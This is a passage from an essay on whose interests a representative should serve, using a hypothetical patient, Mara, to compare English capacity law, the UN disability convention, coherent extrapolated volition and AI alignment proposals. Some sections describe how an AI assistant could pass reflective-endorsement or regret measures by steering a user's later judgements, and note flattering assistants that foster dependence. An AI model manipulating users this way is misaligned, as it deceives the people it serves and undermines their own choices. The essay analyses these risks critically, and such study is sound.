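The cheesecake example is persuasive partly because the woman is disappointed. She wanted cheesecake as a means to feeling safe, and it didn't work, so her desire could count as a mistake under most theories. But people come to value some means for their own sake. Even if Mara first took up hydrology to please her father, she may now love it whether or not he is pleased.

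It is also unclear what we should consult instead. Sotala considers the idea that the learning process works to avoid certain painful feelings, such as feeling worthless or alone. If that were all that mattered, the best thing we could do for people would be to switch those feelings off directly, a conclusion he doesn't accept. The learning process also helps determine when people have such feelings, and it may partly rewrite its own ways of rewarding them. It has no concept of fairness or of staying alive, which only the conscious character can think about. One reader replied that, being a character himself, he didn't particularly care what the player (the learning process) wanted.

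Sotala isn't sure the deeper level has anything we could call values, any more than a brain cell values releasing its chemicals. He suspects that human values lie somewhere between the two levels, if the levels can be separated at all, and says he is confused about how to find them.

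## Which interests a representative should serve

Guardians, doctors and software often have to act for someone before anyone has worked out where that person's values lie. Suppose Mara has to give the agency an answer about her contract by Friday, but a severe infection has put her in hospital and made her delirious. She keeps begging the nurses not to send her away from her father. She had earlier given her aunt the legal power to act for her, so her aunt is now her representative, a term that also covers institutions and systems that act on someone else's behalf.

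### Four instructions for Mara's aunt

The aunt could serve Mara's present wishes. Mara says she wants to stay, so the aunt would turn down the post. The aunt would need no theory of what is good for Mara, and she couldn't overrule her niece by claiming to know her better than she knows herself. But the decision would depend on whatever state Mara is in when someone asks. If the deadline had fallen a week earlier, the aunt would have accepted, although nothing about the post or the father has changed since.

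If the aunt served Mara's reflective goals, she would accept the post, because Mara decided to go after weeks of thought. This keeps the decision from being based on Mara's delirium, but it also gives the aunt no reason to ask why Mara is begging. Perhaps Mara's father told her at visiting time that his breathing is getting worse. A representative who follows this instruction can carry out a plan that the person would have dropped. Such a representative would have kept Arpaly's Emily in her chemistry doctorate.

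Serving idealised preferences would let the aunt take the father's news into account, since a fully informed Mara would know about it. But the aunt cannot ask the fully informed Mara what she wants and has to imagine her answer. Two equally informed versions of Mara may disagree, and the aunt could easily imagine the one who agrees with her, then sincerely report her own opinion as Mara's.

Lastly, the aunt could do whatever she judges best for Mara's well-being. This may be the only instruction that would help someone like Irene if she no longer minded her partner's violence, because all her remaining attitudes might favour staying. When this approach fails, it is typically because the person can't correct her representative's judgment. If the aunt believes that daughters are happiest near their parents, she can hear Mara's objections and conclude that Mara is mistaken.

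The best instruction for a representative may differ from the best theory of well-being. A hedonist who thinks aunts are bad at predicting pleasure could tell the aunt to follow Mara's reflective goals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction about combining many people's preferences, between the procedure a system uses and the standard that makes its results right. So showing that an instruction often goes wrong in practice doesn't refute the theory behind it.

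### Best interests in English law

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* would require the aunt to act in Mara's best interests while Mara lacks decision-making capacity. The Act doesn't define best interests, but it requires the aunt to consider Mara's "past and present wishes and feelings", especially anything she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably influence her if she could decide. The aunt must encourage Mara to take part in the decision as far as possible. Where practicable and appropriate, she must also consult people who care for Mara or take an interest in her welfare, such as her brother.

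The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* describe this as an objective test, distinct from asking what the person would have wanted. They say that no factor on the list has priority over another, but that well-considered written statements are likely to carry particular weight, which gives reflective goals a small advantage. They also say that people often consider "emotional bonds or family obligations" when they decide where to live, so the aunt may not dismiss Mara's attachment to her father as interference with Mara's judgement.

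This combines all four instructions without ranking them. It suits the variety of cases that courts and families face, and it stops a representative from ignoring either side of a conflict. But the aunt still has to weigh everything on the list, and two conscientious aunts could reach opposite answers. The Act protects both if they follow its steps and reasonably believe they are acting in Mara's best interests.

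Its most useful requirement for Mara is that the aunt ask whether Mara is likely to regain capacity, and when. Delirium from an infection often clears within days, so the aunt should call the agency and ask for another fortnight before trying to decide what is good for Mara.

### Will and preferences

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, adopted in 2006, uses a different standard. Article 12 requires measures that affect a person's legal decisions to respect her "rights, will and preferences". The UN committee that monitors the convention said in 2014 that if nobody can establish a person's will and preferences, decisions should follow the best interpretation of them instead of a judgement about her best interests. The legal article *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act: Time to Say Goodbye?* takes the committee to mean that nobody may ever make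 a decision that goes against a person's will and preferences.

That does not help if her will and her preferences conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler proposed that a person's will consists of her deeper and more lasting commitments, including her values and her idea of a good life, while her preferences are her current inclinations. The two usually agree. If they don't, and her ability to make the decision is impaired, then in his view others may give effect to her will. A woman who signed a self-binding directive while well and refuses treatment while manic fits this description closely.

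A related proposal in *Mental health disabilities and human rights protections* is to ask what the person's will and preferences are, and then whether the decision is consistent with them. It would permit treatment without consent outside emergencies only if the person can't act independently, is suffering significant harm, and still can't decide after every effort to support her.

In *The rejection of capacity assessments*, Flynn (2019) objects that testing people's ability to make decisions indirectly discriminates against disabled people. Although such a test can apply to everyone in principle, hardly anyone asks a healthy man to show that he can weigh evidence before he invests his savings in a friend's restaurant. Flynn also raises a dilemma about advance decisions. If staff follow what someone wrote last year, they may have to use force on her while she objects, but if they follow what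 she says today, she has no way to bind herself in advance. Szmukler accepts the use of force in some of these cases, and the supporters of self-binding in the Bipolar UK survey would mostly agree with him.

Even without these objections, his reading wouldn't settle what Mara's aunt should do. Mara's begging is a present preference, but it expresses an attachment at least as deep and lasting as her ambition. If "will" means her deeper commitments, it includes both the attachment and the ambition. A commitment can also last because an illness lasts, as in chronic depression.

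Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, argues that the "best" interpretation need not be just the most accurate one, and that an interpreter should also attend to the rights in the convention. He applies this to a person who wants to leave an institution and also wants to stay healthy, when there is good reason to think she will stop taking her medication if she leaves. She has a right to both independence and health, so the convention offers no single solution. Skowron thinks it shouldn't, because disabled people face the same hard choices as everyone else. This is a fair reply, but it leaves the interpreter considerable discretion, which the phrase "will and preferences" was supposed to remove.

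The World Psychiatric Association has asked the committee to reconsider its position. The association wants the convention to make clear that protecting people with severe mental disorders is legitimate when they can't defend their own interests. It also supports helping them recover the capacity to decide.

England has moved only part of the way towards the convention. The Mental Health Act 1983 lets doctors detain people with a mental disorder and treat them against their will, even if they have decision-making capacity. The Mental Health Act 2025, which became law in October 2025, narrows the grounds for detention. It also requires doctors to consider patients' wishes and feelings, and promotes "advance choice documents", in which people record while well how they want to be treated in a crisis. The government plans to phase in these changes over about ten years. Doctors will keep the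 power to overrule a patient who has capacity, so the reform gives reflective goals more weight but does not make them decisive.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

AI designers also have to write instructions for a representative that may act for millions of people. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely powerful system should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together.

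Yudkowsky began with an easy case. A man asks for box A because he wants a diamond and thinks it is inside, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would go against his decision but serve his volition, and he would agree as soon as someone told him where the diamond was. Yudkowsky used three terms to describe harder cases. "Distance" is how difficult it would be to explain to the present person why her extrapolated self wants something. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolation is, and "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself. The system was to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and to be cautious where spread or muddle is large.

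Mara's case has a large spread because one of her informed selves advises her to go and the other advises her to stay, so a cautious system would leave the choice to her. That seems sensible, but the proposal then gives no guidance in the kind of case where people most want it.

The proposal assumes there is a fact about how each person would develop, and that knowing more and thinking faster would improve her wishes rather than just change them, which Carlsmith disputes. It also gives weight to second-order desires, since it refers to the people we wish we were. The gay man whose parents taught him to be ashamed wishes he were straight, and he becomes straight if the system first makes him more the person he wishes he were. If it starts by letting him know more, he may lose both the shame and the wish. So the order of the improvements matters, and someone has to choose it.

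The system would calculate what people would want without having to change them. But it could make the calculation easier by first making people simpler or more alike, so its designers would need to have it extrapolate from people as they were on a set date.

### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention Yudkowsky's idea only in passing, and say it is far from clear how to put such an abstract principle into practice. They criticize the usual approach in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. Developers commonly show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train the system to produce responses like the preferred ones. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers in the field and found that most relied heavily on "preferences" without defining values.

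The case against using preferences as the target for a long-term assistant runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's preferences change over time and differ between contexts.
2. If they change only because she learns something, the assistant can serve her better informed preferences.
3. But people also change through drift, deliberate choice and oppressive surroundings, and then the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones.
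4. In those cases, her preferences alone can't determine which of them the assistant should serve.
5. So the assistant needs some other standard.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant follow the norms of its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. They suggest that a good assistant admits when it is uncertain what a user wants and doesn't assume that her preferences in one context carry over to another. When options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It respects the values behind her requests, lets those values change in acceptable ways, and doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people, and might try to dissuade a user who wants to hurt someone out of anger.

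For Mara, such an assistant might explain what each option involves and refuse to say which is best. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this but call it something else. The people who compare responses usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, so they are judging how an assistant should behave rather than reporting what they want for themselves.

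The first four steps are convincing, but the fifth allows more than one answer. A theory of well-being could also supply the missing standard. We may need such a theory to define a role anyway, because it is hard to say what makes someone a good guardian without saying what is good for the child. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable ways of changing someone's values, and they concede that it isn't obvious how to draw it. Until someone does, we can't apply the norm against manipulation, which forbids an assistant to succeed by changing Mara.

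Agreed norms can also be bad. Most people in Irene's town might agree that a good adviser tells wives to be patient. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, supports involving affected communities but warns that this puts the burden on them to work out and communicate their values. The quality of the result may then depend on whether they have the institutions to do this, which could worsen existing inequalities.

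### Endorsement by a later self

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change what people want, and try to limit how. They distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The system should promote its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only in ways that meet certain constraints. One of these is reflective endorsement. Let *τ* be everything that happens between the system and the person up to a final time *T*, and let *θ* at time *T* be her preferences at the end. The constraint is

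*D*(*τ*; *θ* at *T*) < *ε*

where *D* measures how dissatisfied she is, looking back, because some readily available alternative now seems better to her. The tolerance *ε* is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designers allow.

An assistant could meet this constraint by changing how the person later rates her options. Suppose *D* is the number of points by which Mara, after three years, would rate the option she rejected above the one she took, and the tolerance is 2. An assistant persuades her to stay at home. With no further influence from it, she would later rate going 5 points above staying, so the constraint rules out that advice. But if the assistant also spends the three years praising her evenings with her father and mentioning every hydrologist who came home disappointed, she might rate going only 1 point above staying. The same advice would then pass, even if everything the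 assistant told her was true.

Kanwal and Tran address this with a separate constraint they call bounded influence. It limits how far a person's preferences can move from what they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The constraint limits both the gap at any moment and the total of the gaps over time. In the example, the assistant moved Mara's rating by 4 points, so a limit of 3 would forbid that change.

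The constraint protects people least when the options are close, because a small push is then enough to change their verdict. If Mara would have rated going only 3 points higher, a shift of 2 points would bring her within the tolerance and stay within the limit. The formula also compares average preferences, which could stay the same even if an assistant made Mara much keener to go in half its possible conversations with her and much less keen in the other half.

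Another of their constraints limits conflict between the four layers. They give the example of someone who takes on more work to support his family and so has less time to spend with them, and suggest that he revise the goal to fit the commitment. But an assistant could also reduce Mara's inner conflict by helping her care less about her father. Bounded influence might prevent this, depending on how the designers measure the change and what limit they set.

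Kanwal and Tran leave these measures and limits open, and say that choosing them involves value judgements. They also recognise that the verdict depends on the final time. Three years later, Mara might endorse having gone, but she might regret it after her father's funeral. They reject avoiding the choice of a time by allowing only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold. Almost anything an assistant could say to Mara would look bad to some future version of her, so under this rule the assistant would usually say nothing.

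### A mode for long-term well-being

More practically, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer at least one version of their assistants that aims at users' long-term well-being, and that users should be free to choose it or not. Current systems learn mostly from judgements about single responses, and those judgements favour agreement and reassurance. The paper cites studies in which people readily followed personal advice from AI systems but were no better off, and in which flattering systems made people more dependent and less willing to help others.

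In the new mode, a user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. If the assistant disagreed with her, it would briefly explain why, and she could always overrule it.

Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once, but after several weeks it could keep her from facing the truth. They suggest three ways to train an assistant to do better, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is to score each response for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. The second is to train a model to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out. The third is to follow users for days or weeks, with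 their consent, and favour the conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

An assistant could also reduce regret by changing how the user sees her decision. It might help her find reasons to be content with whatever she chose, which Gilbert's research on the psychological immune system suggests people tend to do anyway. If Mara turned down the post, a few weeks of sympathetic conversation about how dull fieldwork can be would probably reduce her measured regret. Much of the protection against this would have to come from the separate limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement that Anderson and colleagues want, because measured regret can fall whether the user made a better decision or just came to believe a more comfortable story about it.

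They answer the charge of paternalism by pointing out that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any challenge and can override it. They grant that defaults and labels can still steer people. A subtler problem is that they want the assistant to justify its challenges by the user's stated goals. If Mara tells her coach that she plans to go abroad, the coach may treat her dread as an obstacle to overcome. It would then be giving her reflective goal authority simply because she had put that goal, and not her dread, into words.

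### Drawing out values through guided reflection

Another approach is to help people reflect before the system learns from them. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested this with 30 people at a Canadian university. In the first study, 21 participants watched a simulated agent pick apples on a small grid divided into four orchards with different owners. They had to teach the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour.

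Each participant judged a few varied examples and explained the judgements. A language model, GPT-3.5, then listed the features the participant seemed to be using and suggested others. The participant said whether these features mattered and could revise earlier answers. The next question was about the example for which the system's prediction was least certain. Afterwards, a language model used the whole conversation to predict how the participant would judge new examples. The conversation took about 16 minutes on average.

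The system's predictions scored 68% on an accuracy measure where guessing scores 50%. A comparison system that saw the same kinds of examples and explanations, but held no reflective conversation, scored 59%. In the second study, nine participants judged what a self-driving car should do when someone was bound to be harmed. The system scored 65% and the comparison system 53%, but with so few participants, the difference could be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

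Reflection wasn't always the best way to learn people's judgements. In the second study, a simple statistical model trained on 30 of a participant's answers, with no conversation, was right 79% of the time. The same kind of model scored only 59% on respectfulness, where people disagreed more about what mattered.

The researchers scored the system against judgements that participants gave after talking to it. In interviews, several participants said its suggestions had changed their idea of respect, and Blair and colleagues write that the suggestions "actively shaped" participants' definitions. So some of the system's advantage may come from changing the views it was meant to predict. A third of the participants in the first study revised their earlier answers, compared with one of the nine in the second. The researchers regard this as useful reflection, and it may well have been. A better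 test would be to ask people again a month later, or to give some of them deliberately odd suggestions and see whether they adopted those too.

The experiments were also about how an agent should treat others, not what was good for the participants. If a system used the method with Mara, its first guess might be that she cares about her career and her father's safety. She could accept that as fair and never mention the evenings at his kitchen table.

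### What developers tell their assistants

AI companies have adopted parts of these ideas in their published rules. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, and to avoid flattery. The constitution accepts reliance that a user would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but this changes if she has said she wants to learn. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for model behavior, also warns against flattery. In October 2025 the company added guidance against encouraging users to become isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant.

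Both sets of rules give some weight to present wishes and some to longer-term interests, much as English law does. Anthropic's test of reflective endorsement has the same weakness as Kanwal and Tran's constraint, since an assistant that talks to someone every day can affect what she would endorse. The rules against flattery and manipulation reduce that risk. Published rules are also only evidence of what a company intends, and Anderson and colleagues note that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering.

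### Supporting the decision instead of ranking its sides

A representative could avoid deciding in advance whether a person's reflective goals or feelings matter more. She would help the person reflect, treat the person's feelings as evidence about what is at stake, and prefer steps the person can later reverse. Parts of this approach appear in the Mental Capacity Act, in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account of a good assistant, and in Kanwal and Tran's advice to keep a person's options open when her preferences are uncertain.

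Mara's aunt would first ask the agency to wait, then try to find out why Mara is begging. If Mara believes that someone is taking her away tonight, the aunt can reassure her. If her father has had bad news, the aunt can write it down so that Mara can consider it when she is thinking clearly. Once Mara is well, the aunt might ask whether the contract could include a long visit home each winter.

*Conceptualising ‘Undue Influence’ in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities* considers someone who asks a friend for help with a decision about contraception or a personal loan. It suggests that a friend who only handed over the relevant information would have done the job badly, because a good friend also asks questions and says when something seems wrong. This gives the friend influence, and the more the person depends on her, the harder it is for anyone to tell whether the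 decision is still the person's own. Supported decision-making can therefore still change the person, but it makes the influence easier to notice, because the friend has to give her reasons and the person can answer them.

It is also slow, and waiting can settle the matter. If the agency gives the post to someone else while Mara recovers, she will stay at home without anyone having decided that she should. It also isn't always clear which option is reversible. If Mara takes the post, she can later resign and fly home, but she can't get back the winter she would have spent with her father. Some goods also require commitment. A person can't have a child on a trial basis, and someone who takes every job that way may never become very good at any of them.

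In an emergency there may be no time for this procedure. Doctors treating a man who is bleeding and refusing a transfusion have to decide whether his refusal should prevail. Under the procedure, they might ask him why, look for a written statement and phone his wife, but if he loses consciousness before they finish, they will need a ranking after all.

Mara's aunt is luckier, because she may be able to keep both options open. If the agency won't wait beyond Friday, she can sign, provided the contract lets Mara withdraw without a penalty. Mara could then turn the post down the following week, but she couldn't reclaim it once it had gone to someone else. If withdrawing would cost Mara a year's salary, her aunt would have to decide what matters more to Mara, relying only on Mara's plans and pleas and her own judgement.
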